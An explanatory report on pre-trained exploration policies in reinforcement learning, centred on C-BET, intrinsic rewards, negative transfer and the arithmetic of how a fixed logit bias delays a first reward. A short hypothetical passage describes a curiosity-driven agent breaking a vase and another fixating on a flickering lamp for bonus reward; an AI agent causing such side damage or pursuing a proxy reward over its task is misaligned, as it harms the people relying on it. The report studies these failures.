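# When a learned exploration policy works against the task: slow reward discovery and harmful states in reinforcement learning

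## What exploration is and how it can be learned in advance

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Exploration means trying actions whose value the agent does not yet know, instead of repeating those that have already produced rewards. The agent needs to explore because a mediocre habit tends to reinforce itself when the agent learns from the experience its own behaviour produces, as Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) point out in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*.

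Most agents start exploring from scratch on each new task. Some researchers have instead trained an agent to explore before giving it any task, then carried the learned behaviour into new environments, hoping the agent would find rewards sooner. It often does, but the learned behaviour can also lead the agent away from the reward or into harm. This report examines both failures.

### A key, a door and a goal

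DoorKey, part of the MiniGrid collection, is a small simulated gridworld that researchers often use to test exploration. In the version that *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes, a wall divides a six-by-six grid into two rooms. The agent and a key start in the same room. The agent must fetch the key, unlock the door between the rooms, and reach a goal tile on the other side. The positions of the wall, door, key, agent and goal change with each attempt, called an episode.

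The *state* is the situation at a given moment: where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. The *actions* are the moves the agent can make, here turning left or right, going forward, picking up, dropping, toggling (which opens doors) and declaring itself done. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A MiniGrid agent sees only the cells in front of it, so its policy works from partial observations, but the same definitions apply.

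The *extrinsic reward* is the reward that defines the task. In DoorKey, the agent receives it only at the goal and earns nothing for taking the key or opening the door. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the reward for success after t steps as 1 − 0.9·t/t_max, where t_max is the step limit. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent earns 0.82 if it reaches the goal at step 20 and 0.19 if it does so at step 90.

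What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a final reward of 1 with γ = 0.99, which is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17, so the agent gains slightly by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, only the reward from the next step counts. The *value function* V(s) is the agent's expected return when it starts in state s and follows its policy.

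Values spread backwards from rewards, which is why the first reward matters so much. Murphy works through a corridor of three ordinary cells with a goal at one end, where γ = 0.9 and all estimates start at zero. In the first episode that reaches the goal, the agent learns only that the step into the goal is worth 1. In the next episode, the cell one step further back gets a value of 0.9, and in the episode after that, the far cell gets 0.81. Every estimate stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so before then the agent has no basis for preferring one action over another.

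DoorKey has a *sparse reward*, meaning that the reward is zero for almost all states and actions. Random moves are a poor way to find such a reward. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that this gridworld is particularly hard because the action that picks up the key works only in the few states where the agent stands correctly in front of it, and the action that opens the door works in just one state, with the key in hand and the door straight ahead. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. Before the first reward, no action looks better than the others, so the agent in effect moves at random.

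### From scores to probabilities

A neural network that represents a policy does not usually produce probabilities directly. It produces a *logit* for each action, an unnormalised score f(s,a) that can be any real number. The softmax function σ then turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(f(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(f(s,b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b. In Murphy's example with two actions, scores of 4 and 6 give probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, while scores of 4.9 and 5.1 give 0.45 and 0.55. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so 104 and 106 would also give 0.12 and 0.88. The lower-scoring action's probability never reaches zero, though with a difference of 8 it is only about 1 in 3,000.

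Adding a number c to an action's logit multiplies the odds of that action against any other by e^c, an effect that later methods depend on. Suppose the agent stands in front of the key with logits of 1 for going forward, 0 for picking up and 0 for turning left. The probabilities are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Adding 2 to the logit for picking up multiplies its odds against either other action by e² ≈ 7.4. The probabilities become 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, although the agent has learned nothing new about the task.

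### Rewards that the agent computes for itself

Because the environment gives so little guidance, many methods use an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes itself, usually for novelty or surprise.

The simplest bonuses are based on visit counts. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the bonus can be 1/N(s) or 1/√N(s). Under the square-root version, a first visit earns 1 and a hundredth earns 0.1, so the agent tends towards states it has rarely visited. Plain counts fail when the observations are images, because hardly any image occurs twice. Pseudo-counts instead estimate how familiar an observation is from its similarity to earlier ones.

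A different approach rewards prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict the results of its actions and earns a bonus when the model is wrong, on the assumption that a bad prediction indicates an unfamiliar state. This assumption fails when outcomes are random. A television showing static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the agent may keep watching it for the bonus, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, often called Curiosity, tries to avoid this problem by making its predictions in a learned representation that keeps what the agent's actions can affect and drops much of the rest.

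Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent predicts. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and the predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce its output on the observations x that the agent has collected. The bonus is the squared error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², which is large on unfamiliar observations and shrinks as similar ones accumulate. Because the target always gives the same output for the same input, a random transition does not by itself keep the error high. The bonus is harder to interpret than a visit count because, as *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes, it is a distance in a learned space, and how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on the details of training.

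Burda and colleagues trained agents with only the RND bonus, and no task reward, in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. The agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. They also scored points without being trained to, because they had to collect keys and open doors to reach new rooms, and the game gives points for both. Exploration therefore helped with the task, but only partly. Once picking up an object had become routine, the agents had no reason to keep doing it, and their scores were not consistently high.

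A high intrinsic reward also does not guarantee good exploration, with or without a task. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which is the only way to settle whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display that shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. With a count-based bonus summed over 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips the inspection, because the display keeps producing varied observations. Rewarding surprise leads to the same choice at every discount factor between 0 and 1. The example was designed to show this failure, and the proofs concern policies that maximise the bonus exactly rather than those a training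 run would find, so they leave open how often this happens in practice.

### From a bonus to a policy learned in advance

The usual way to use an intrinsic reward is to add it to the extrinsic one while the agent learns the task:

r = r_e + λ·r_i

Here r_e is the extrinsic reward, r_i is the intrinsic reward, and λ is the bonus's weight, which can shrink over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that using this sum in effect replaces the original problem with a different one. The weight must also be chosen carefully, because the size of prediction errors varies widely between environments and during training. This setting is learning from scratch, often called "tabula rasa" in papers. A single policy starts with no prior experience, and everything it learns about exploring serves a single task.

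Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, object that people do not explore like this, because they bring experience from earlier places to each new one. They propose two phases instead. In pre-training, the agent moves through one or more environments with no task and learns an *exploration policy* that maximises the discounted sum of intrinsic rewards alone. At transfer, it enters a new environment with a task and learns a *task policy* for the extrinsic reward, guided by the exploration policy. Their own method, Change-Based Exploration Transfer (C-BET), rewards rare states and rare changes to the environment, and adds the exploration policy's logits to the task policy's.

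In *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), for example, the agent explores in DoorKey and then receives the task Unlock, which has the same two rooms, key and door but ends when the door opens. A habit of seeking out keys and doors should be nearly ideal preparation for Unlock.

The two schemes differ in how they are affected when the intrinsic reward fades, as it normally does when things become familiar. In a summed reward, this fading is useful because the extrinsic part gradually takes over. In pre-training it is a problem, because, as Parisi and colleagues point out, any policy is optimal once all the intrinsic rewards have fallen to zero. Their method therefore has to keep the bonus from vanishing. It then passes on preferences for actions rather than a bonus, and these stored preferences do not fade with familiarity unless the designer arranges for it.

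There is also more than one way to use a stored policy, depending partly on the learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm learns from actions that the agent's current policy chose. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that another policy, the *behaviour policy*, chose, so an exploration policy can gather experience for a task policy without being part of it. Other methods keep one policy close to another by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, D(p‖q) = Σ p(a)·log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when the two give every action the same probability and grows as they become more different. If p is the pair 0.12 and 0.88 from above and q is an even split, the divergence is about 0.33, using natural logarithms.

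Earlier learning helps only if it suits the new task. *The Role of Exploration for Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Balloch, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that measuring the similarity of two tasks in advance is difficult if not impossible, because an agent has to discover an environment's rules and rewards by acting in it. A poor match can cause *negative transfer*, in which the agent learns worse with the transferred knowledge than it would have from scratch. In *Reset & Distill* (2024), for example, two standard algorithms mastered push-wall, a simulated robot arm task, from scratch, with success rates close to 1. When they learned it after training on other tasks, their success rates stayed significantly lower.

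Negative transfer can also follow a good start. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a value function pre-trained on 64 robot tasks began well ahead of an untrained one on unfamiliar scenes and objects. It had lost that lead by the next round of training and was behind after that. The cause is uncertain, but one possible explanation is that a network loses some of its capacity to learn as training goes on.

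Parisi and colleagues found negative transfer of exploration policies in several of the methods they compared with C-BET. RND, Curiosity and RIDE (a method that rewards actions for their impact on a learned representation of the state) did better from scratch than after pre-training in all but the easiest gridworlds. MiniGrid is simple and deterministic, so the predictive models behind these bonuses quickly became accurate, and the rewards disappeared before the policies had learned to explore. The agents therefore carried over behaviour that was close to random, so their results do not prove that strong exploration interferes with a task. The more troubling possibility is that a policy learns to explore well during pre-training, but in a way that is wrong for the new task.

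### Two ways for exploration to work against the task

Parisi and colleagues assumed that looking for rare changes helps an agent find extrinsic reward faster. In a short paragraph on the limitations of C-BET, they acknowledge that exploration and the task may be misaligned, in which case "a highly exploratory policy may slow down the discovery of extrinsic rewards". Their example is an environment with "dangerous states or harmful objects" that the agent should avoid, although they would have aroused its curiosity in pre-training.

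Harmful states and slow reward discovery are better treated as separate problems, although the paper presents the first as an instance of the second. Suppose that the goal tile in DoorKey is in the first room, a few steps from the agent. An exploration policy that has learned to value keys and doors will steer the agent to the key, through the door and into the second room, so it may take many episodes to discover the reward. Now suppose that the goal is in the second room, and that beside the key is a vase that breaks if the agent toggles it. A breaking vase is a rare change, so a policy trained to seek rare changes may well break it. The agent can still reach the goal promptly and collect the full reward, but finding the reward sooner does not undo the damage.

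In this setting, "misaligned" means that two policies inside one learner conflict. The exploration policy keeps the preferences it formed in pre-training, while the task policy learns from the extrinsic reward. Reward hacking is a different problem, in which an agent maximises a reward that fails to express what its designers wanted. A misaligned exploration policy will favour the wrong actions even when the extrinsic reward describes the task correctly, including a penalty for broken vases, because it was trained without that reward.

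## How C-BET adds a fixed exploration policy to a task policy

C-BET consists of an intrinsic reward for pre-training and a rule for combining two policies at transfer. A designer could replace either part and keep the other. For example, Parisi and colleagues also applied the rule to policies that they had pre-trained with visit counts, RND, Curiosity and RIDE.

### A reward for rare states and rare changes

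Most bonuses depend only on what the agent has already seen. An agent that has counted many doors in one building has little reason to try the doors in the next. Parisi and colleagues object that people behave differently, since someone who has pressed hundreds of doorbells may still feel drawn to press another. They want the exploration policy to learn what is interesting about environments in general, and their hypothesis is that rare changes are. Their reward is

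r_i(s,a,s') = 1 / (N(s') + N(c))

Here s' is the state that follows action a, c is the change from s to s', and N is a count or pseudo-count. The two counts are added in the denominator, so the bonus is large only if both the state and the change are rare. An agent that has reached s' three times and produced the change c twice gets a bonus of 0.2. If it has instead produced c 997 times, the bonus is 0.001.

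C-BET has to distinguish changes in the environment from changes in the agent's view, because turning on the spot changes what the agent sees without changing the environment. Parisi and colleagues therefore join four views, taken facing north, east, south and west, into a panorama that stays the same when the agent turns. They define c as the difference between the panoramas before and after an action.

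The C-BET paper compared this reward with two alternatives, using randomly collected experience from a small gridworld with a key and a door. The first was only a bonus for rarely visited states, and it was higher for going into the corners than for picking up the key. The second multiplied that bonus by the size of the change. It favoured moving around because the observations arbitrarily encode the agent as 10 and the key as 5, which makes the agent's own movement look like a large change. The C-BET reward was highest for picking up the key, because it depends on how often a change occurs, not on its size.

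Rarer interactions also earn larger intrinsic rewards. To open a locked door, the agent has to walk to the key, pick it up, walk to the door and use it, so during pre-training it opens doors less often than it picks up keys, and picks up keys less often than it moves. Opening a door therefore earns the largest intrinsic reward of the three.

The agent learns one exploration policy for all the pre-training environments, which must have the same actions and dynamics. If the agent "dies" in a state, the episode ends and the agent receives no more bonuses. The reward contains no other signal that a state is harmful.

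### Why the counts reset at random

C-BET keeps its bonus from vanishing by resetting the counts from time to time, but the timing matters.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) had already used counts that reset every episode in *RIDE*. Their bonus is the distance between the learned representations of two successive states, divided by the square root of the number of visits to the new state in the current episode. Without the division, an agent could collect bonuses indefinitely by moving back and forth between two very different states. Parisi and colleagues accept this solution when the agent also receives extrinsic rewards, but they argue, using a four-state example, that it can fail when the agent receives only intrinsic rewards.

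The agent always starts in A and can go to B or D. From B it can only alternate between B and C, and it cannot leave D. A good exploration policy would visit both branches. For simplicity, suppose the bonus is 1/N(s'), there is no discounting, and an episode lasts six moves. Going to B and alternating with C earns 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 3.67. Going to D and staying there earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45. If the counts return to zero at the start of each episode, the first route always earns more, so a policy that maximises the bonus never visits D. If the counts carry over, a second episode between B and C earns only 1.23, so the agent does better by going to D.

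Resetting the counts at the start of each episode also inflates the bonus for states near the starting point, because the agent always reaches them when the counts are empty. C-BET instead resets the counts with a small probability p at each time step, so a new episode often begins with the old counts in place. Over many resets, common states and changes have high counts more of the time than rare ones do, so the policy learns to prefer the rare ones.

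Parisi and colleagues require p ≤ 1 − γ_i, where γ_i is the discount factor for intrinsic rewards. Their reason comes from a standard reinterpretation of discounting, in which rewards keep their full value but the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ_i. The process survives to step t with probability γ_i^t, so the expected sum of rewards equals the discounted sum. It lasts 1/(1 − γ_i) steps on average, and the average time between count resets should be at least that long. If γ_i is 0.99, the average is 100 steps, so p can be at most 0.01.

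The same state earns different rewards at different times, whereas standard theory assumes a constant reward function. Other bonuses based on counts or prediction errors have the same defect. Parisi and colleagues consider it harmless in practice because the rewards change slowly.

### Adding the logits

At transfer, a second network starts to learn the task. Parisi and colleagues train both policies with IMPALA, an algorithm in which many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel for one central learner. IMPALA learns a policy σ(f) together with a value function V, and makes an action more likely if it turns out better than V predicted. Pre-training yields the logits f_i and the value function V_i, both fitted to intrinsic rewards. The task policy is then

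π_TASK(a|s) = σ(f_e(s,a) + f_i(s,a))

The logits f_i stay frozen so that the agent does not forget what is interesting while it learns the task. Training updates only f_e and a new value function V_e, using only extrinsic rewards. In the published code, sparisi's *cbet* repository, the transfer command loads the saved exploration model and sets the intrinsic reward weight to zero.

Since adding logits multiplies odds, the task policy is the product of σ(f_e) and σ(f_i), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example of the agent in front of the key, f_i is 1 for going forward, 2 for picking up and 0 for turning left. If the task does not need the key, training might raise f_e for going forward from 0 to 3 and leave it at 0 for the other two actions. The probability of going forward would then rise from 0.24 to 0.87, leaving 0.12 for picking up and 0.02 for turning left.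 The agent would still be about seven times as likely to pick up the key as to turn left, entirely because of f_i.

In principle, the agent can still learn any final policy despite the fixed bias. If the best logits for the task are g, a flexible enough network can learn f_e = g − f_i, which cancels the bias. However, the bias changes how the agent behaves before f_e has learned anything useful, and therefore the experience from which f_e learns. Parisi and colleagues expect f_e to overtake f_i slowly as the agent finds extrinsic rewards.

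C-BET could have transferred the value function in the same way, by setting V_e(s) = V(s) + V_i(s) with V_i frozen and only V learning. The C-BET paper rejects this option to confine exploration to the policy and keep the value function on the task. V_i predicts future novelty, so a room full of unopened boxes may have a high V_i although it is worth nothing to the task. The paper argues that without V_i, V_e can become an accurate estimate of extrinsic return, which makes the policy greedier for extrinsic rewards. It presents this as a belief about what works better, based partly on the expectation that f_i will often lead the agent to extrinsic rewards, which holds only if exploration and the task favor the same behavior.

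In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) combined a fixed policy with a trainable one more cautiously. They added a learned correction to the actions of an existing robot controller. They initialized the last layer of the correcting network to zero, so the robot began by behaving exactly as the controller would. They also trained the value estimate alone for a while before letting the correction change, because a poor estimate can spoil a good policy. C-BET's f_e starts from random values instead. Parisi and colleagues assume that the policy will still follow f_i at first, but they blame those random values for the failure on the one MiniGrid task that no method learned.

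The same rule does not directly fit DreamerV3, which learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop. Its policy reads the world model's internal state instead of the raw observation, so a frozen policy is of little use without the world model it was trained with. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* solves this by running two complete copies of DreamerV3 and adding the logits from both, which doubles the already large amount of graphics memory that training needs.

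*CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination for simulated robots. It produces each action by refining random noise in many small steps. At each step, a frozen exploration policy pre-trained with RND and a trainable task policy each supply a direction, and the agent follows a weighted average of the two. Under certain conditions, this approximates the product of the two policies, each raised to the power of its weight. In C-BET, both powers are 1. The combination improved one algorithm's average return on a four-legged walking task from −24 to 1,425. At evaluation, CFG-Policy drops the exploration policy and uses only the task policy. Dropping f_i in C-BET would change the agent's learned behaviour, because f_e has learned only to complement f_i.

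### An older bias that learning could overwrite

Parisi and colleagues trace the fixed bias to *On Amount and Quality of Bias in Reinforcement Learning* (1999), in which Hailu and Sommer asked how much prior knowledge speeds up learning and which kind helps most. Their agent was a point robot in a labyrinth of 16 states. It could turn left, turn right or go forward, and it received a reward of 1 for entering the goal state and nothing otherwise. The shortest route from its starting state to the goal took five actions.

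The robot learned by Q-learning, which estimates Q(s,a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. Before learning began, Hailu and Sommer set the initial Q-values from a *belief matrix*, which had a row for each state and a column for each action. A high entry made the robot more likely to choose an action from the start, and a strongly negative one practically excluded it. The robot chose its actions with a softmax over Q/T, where T is a temperature that falls during training, so the initial beliefs shaped its behaviour much as f_i does in C-BET.

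Hailu and Sommer tried five biases, averaging ten runs of 100 attempts for each. They measured the average number of actions per attempt before the robot's performance settled, and compared it with an unbiased learner's.

| Knowledge in the belief matrix | Reduction in average number of actions |
|---|---|
| Avoid actions that hit a wall at once | 22.7% |
| Also prefer actions that cannot lead to a collision one step later | 41.7% |
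| Exclude one of two action sequences with the same result | 45.3% |
| Correct actions for states a few actions from the goal | 23.9% |
| Correct actions for states many actions from the goal | 75.9% |

The bias that looked one step ahead for collisions saved 41.7% of the actions, but the robot ended with a worse policy than the unbiased learner. In one corner state, this bias excluded going forward into the wall and made turning left less attractive than turning right, because the robot would hit a wall if it turned left and then went forward. Hailu and Sommer attribute the worse policy to the designer's exclusions, which remove mostly irrelevant possibilities but can also remove useful ones, leaving the learner with a suboptimal solution. An unbiased learner keeps every possibility and will find an optimal policy if it has enough time and reward. They add that this guarantee may matter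 little in practice, where an agent that quickly becomes almost optimal can be preferable to one that learns perfectly but slowly.

Their explanation needs a further step, because Q-learning can in principle correct any initial value. But it corrects values only for actions the robot tries, and as the temperature falls the robot hardly ever tries an action with a low value. Hailu and Sommer's use of a discount factor of 1 may also have contributed. Without discounting, a detour to the goal was worth as much as the shortest route, so the reward gave the robot little reason to abandon a detour that its initial beliefs favoured.

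Initial bias has better theoretical support when the initial Q-values come from a potential function. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner initialized this way makes the same updates as one that receives a particular kind of extra reward, which is known to leave the optimal policy unchanged. A potential assigns one number to each state, so it raises or lowers the Q-values of all actions in that state by the same amount. Hailu and Sommer's beliefs and C-BET's logits both distinguish between actions in the same state, so the proof does not cover them.

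C-BET also differs from its model in how long the bias lasts. In the labyrinth, each update moved a Q-value nine tenths of the way to its new estimate, so trying an action once erased most of the initial bias about it. In C-BET, f_i stays in the sum permanently, so f_e has to learn an opposing preference wherever f_i is wrong. The labyrinth experiment is small and used hand-written biases, but it shows a bias that sped up learning and still left the agent worse off, even though learning could overwrite it.

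### Where transfer helped

Parisi and colleagues ran their main experiments in MiniGrid. In the most ambitious version, the agent pre-trained in three environments, switching after each episode but keeping a single set of counts. KeyCorridorS3R3 has a key, a ball and both locked and unlocked doors. BlockedUnlockPickup adds a box, and MultiRoom-N4-S5 has more rooms. The agent therefore met every type of object but not every way of using them. In particular, it never learned that a box can contain a key.

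They then transferred the policy to ten tasks that require the agent to open doors, fetch objects or reach a goal on the far side of several rooms. They count seven as new, although only KeyCorridorS3R3 and BlockedUnlockPickup match a pre-training environment exactly. For comparison, they also pre-trained agents in a single environment, either DoorKey or KeyCorridor, and trained others from scratch on the sum of both rewards.

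Parisi and colleagues first tested the agent before it had learned anything from extrinsic rewards. Over 100 episodes in each environment, they counted the distinct interactions that changed something and the episodes in which the agent happened to reach the goal. Repeatedly picking up and dropping a key in the same place counted as only two interactions. C-BET had the most interactions and the highest success rate, and it had some success in all ten environments, including the ObstructedMaze tasks, where the agent must open boxes to find the keys.

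Only pre-training with plain visit counts was competitive with C-BET. The resulting policies did well in familiar environments, but in the ObstructedMaze tasks they interacted with many objects and seldom reached the goal. Frequent interaction is therefore not enough for success, even in tasks that consist mostly of interacting with objects.

After pre-training in three environments, the C-BET agents began most tasks with nearly optimal policies. C-BET was the only method to transfer successfully to MultiRoom-N6, and the only one to solve ObstructedMaze-2Dlhb, the hardest of the ten, with or without pre-training. It also did best among the methods that learned from scratch, so part of its advantage comes from the reward itself rather than transfer.

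A second set of experiments tested whether the exploration policy would work with realistic images. The agent moved through scanned rooms in the Habitat simulator, going forward 25 centimetres or turning 10 degrees at each step. Parisi and colleagues ran each method with seven random seeds. After two million steps in one apartment, C-BET had covered almost all of it, about twice as much as any other method. In seven unfamiliar scenes, it visited more than twice as many places as the other methods, and several of those often did worse than random movement. Habitat gave no extrinsic reward, so these results show how well each method explored, but not whether that exploration helps with a task.

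The MiniGrid results are good evidence that a fixed bias can help when it suits the task. All ten tasks involve doors, and most also involve keys, boxes or balls. A policy biased towards such objects will usually make progress towards the reward, so these tasks are a favourable test of the assumption that looking for rare changes leads to reward sooner.

### A proposed remedy and the missing hazards

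For cases where the assumption fails, Parisi and colleagues offer a remedy in a footnote. If exploration and the task are misaligned, they write, one can use

π_TASK(a|s) = σ(α·f_i(s,a) + f_e(s,a))

and let α shrink over time, much as designers often reduce the probability of a random action in ε-greedy exploration. The footnote gives no schedule for α, and the paper reports no test of the idea. In all the transfer results above, α was in effect 1 throughout.

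The experiments also don't test the dangerous states that the paper mentions among its limitations. None of the ten tasks contains a hazard, so an agent that toggles and picks up objects indiscriminately loses only time. MiniGrid has tasks with hazards. In Farama's *Lava Gap*, the agent has to pass through a narrow opening in a strip of lava, and touching the lava ends the episode with a reward of zero. The documentation recommends the task for studying safe exploration. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), which appeared ten months before the C-BET paper, used this task and another in which the agent must avoid moving obstacles.

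## Why a fixed exploration bias can delay the first task reward

A fixed bias changes the probability of each choice, and a sparse reward usually depends on many correct choices in a row. Those probabilities multiply, so even a moderate bias in the wrong direction can greatly delay an agent's first reward. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

### Five correct choices in a row

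Suppose the agent has two actions in every state and reaches the goal only if it chooses correctly five times in a row. One mistake ends the episode without a reward. The task logits f_e start at zero, so the exploration logits f_i alone determine what the agent does. If f_i favours neither action, each choice is correct with probability 1/2, and the agent reaches the goal in 1 in 32 episodes on average.

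Suppose f_i gives the wrong action a logit 2 higher than the right one. The probability of a correct choice falls to 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.119. The probability of five correct choices in a row is 0.119⁵ ≈ 0.000024, so the agent succeeds about once in 41,500 episodes. If the bias instead favours the right action by the same amount, each choice is correct with probability 0.881 and the agent succeeds about once in 1.9 episodes.

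An exploration policy will usually be right in some states and wrong in others. Each state where the bias is wrong instead of right multiplies the average wait by e², or about 7.4:

| States where the bias is wrong | Average episodes per success |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 1.9 |
| 1 of 5 | 14 |
| 2 of 5 | 103 |
| 3 of 5 | 761 |
| 4 of 5 | 5,620 |
| 5 of 5 | 41,500 |

With no bias, finding the first reward takes 32 episodes. A bias that is wrong in one state still takes fewer episodes than that, but one that is wrong in two states takes more.

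The bias can also delay the first reward by far more than it can speed it up, saving about 30 episodes at best and adding more than 41,000 at worst. If it were entirely right in 999 of a thousand such tasks and entirely wrong in one, the average wait would be about 43 episodes, longer than without any bias. An experimenter who tried ten of these tasks would probably see only the benefit.

For a chain of n choices and a bias of b logits against the right action, the average wait for the first reward is (1 + e^b)^n episodes. With ten choices and a bias of 2 logits, that is about 1.7 billion episodes, compared with 1,024 without a bias.

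A wrong turn does less harm in real gridworlds than it does here, because the agent can usually turn back and several routes may lead to the goal. It still uses up steps, though, and MiniGrid episodes have a step limit.

### Learning before and after the first reward

The task logits could in principle correct the bias before the agent finds its first reward, but they receive almost no learning signal. As long as every reward is zero, the value function V_e learns to predict zero, and once it does, no action turns out better or worse than predicted.

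The policy can still change slightly before the first reward. V_e starts with random errors, which cause a few meaningless updates. The training loss in the C-BET experiments also includes an entropy term with a weight of 0.0005, which favours spreading probability more evenly over the actions. If applied to the combined policy, this term would slowly weaken f_i even without a reward, but it provides no information about where the reward is.

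*POPE* (2026) describes a similar failure in language models trained on hard problems with reinforcement learning. One common objective gives credit if at least one of k attempts succeeds, but models trained on it did not start learning on problems where their initial chance of success was near zero. Entropy bonuses did not help either, because the entropy grew out of control.

Once the agent has found the reward, the bias still slows learning, though less. In a single choice where the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the expected reward equals p, the probability of the right action. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the gradient for an action's logit is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. For the right action, this is p(1 − p). Since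 f_i is constant, the gradient for f_e is the same. It is 0.25 without a bias and 0.105 with a bias of 2 against the right action.

The agent tries the right action with probability p, and each success raises that action's logit in proportion to 1 − p. A biased agent therefore learns more from each success than an unbiased one, in the ratio 0.881 to 0.5, but learns more slowly overall only because it succeeds less often.

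In this one-choice task, starting with the wrong bias only doubles the time the agent needs to reach p = 0.881, compared with starting with no bias. The gradient is symmetric around p = 0.5, so getting from 0.119 to 0.5 takes as long as getting from 0.5 to 0.881. In the five-choice task, the gradient for each logit is the probability of completing the whole chain times 1 − p. This is about 0.00002 with the wrong bias, more than 700 times smaller than the 0.016 without one. Most of the delay therefore comes from how rarely the agent completes the chain.

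Mei and colleagues also proved that softmax policy gradient converges to the best action from any starting logits in a problem with a single state. After t updates, the policy's expected reward is within 1/(c²t) of the best possible reward, where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If the agent stores a separate logit for each action, adding a constant f_i is equivalent to starting from f_i, so the theorem also covers a fixed bias. In the example with two actions, the bound is 4/t without a bias and about 70/t with one. Correcting the bias is harder with a neural network, because f_e has to learn the opposite of f_i in every state where the bias is wrong.

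With more than two actions, a bias can also draw the agent towards a second-best reward. Mei and colleagues use an example in which three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and two starting policies both choose the worst action 94% of the time. The first policy chooses the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and it converges within about 100 iterations. The second policy swaps those two probabilities, and Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, report that it takes more than 7,000 iterations. At the start, the second-best action's logit rises more than four times as fast as the best action's, because the agent tries it five times as often. The policy soon concentrates on the second-best action and then rarely tries the best one.

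Mei and Osband propose to weight each update by a function of the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average, multiplied by its surprisal, −log π(a). This reduces the influence of rare bad actions, which otherwise lower the average and make the favoured action look good. For a limiting version of the method, they prove a bound on the time needed to escape from near a bad starting point. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the favoured action's probability and the best action's. The method cannot shorten the search for a first reward, because if all rewards are zero, all advantages are zero too and the agent learns nothing. The theory in both papers also assumes exact gradients, which use the rewards of all actions, including those the agent has never tried.

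### Biased experience and a biased objective

As a fixed bias, f_i affects which experience the agent collects and how fast it learns, but not which policy is best. Silver and colleagues show why with their robot controllers. They treat the fixed controller as part of the environment. In this modified environment, a learned correction a has the effect that the controller's action plus a would have in the original. The rewards and the discount factor stay the same, so learning the correction is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The same reasoning applies to C-BET if we imagine that the environment receives f_e, adds f_i and then draws an action. The behaviour that earns the most extrinsic reward is the same with or without f_i, and f_e can produce it by cancelling f_i if the network is flexible enough.

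A summed reward, r_e + λ·r_i, can change which policy is best. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, while a flickering lamp gives a weighted bonus of 0.02 at every step and never becomes familiar. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the lamp forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, so the best policy for the summed reward is to ignore the goal. An agent with a fixed bias towards the lamp might also watch it for a long time, but reaching the goal would remain its best policy.

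Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, warn that intrinsic rewards can often unintentionally change the set of optimal policies and so lead to suboptimal behaviour. They convert intrinsic rewards into a potential-based form and prove that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In two small gridworlds, DoorKey and Cliff Walking, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the proof to potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, provided the potentials meet a condition at the end of the episode.

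More training therefore gives f_e more chances to find the reward and correct a fixed bias. But if the agent is trained on a summed reward that favours the lamp, more training makes it better at watching the lamp.

An agent may not find the best policy even if that policy stays the same, as Hailu and Sommer showed with their robot. If the agent has not found the reward when its training budget runs out, it has failed at the task, whatever its objective was.

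### Where transfer hurt in the C-BET experiments

Transfer made learning worse in several cases in the C-BET experiments. The most widespread case involved the near-random policies from RIDE, Curiosity and RND, which Parisi and colleagues found harmful in every task except Unlock and DoorKey. These methods did worst after pre-training in three environments, the setup that helped C-BET most.

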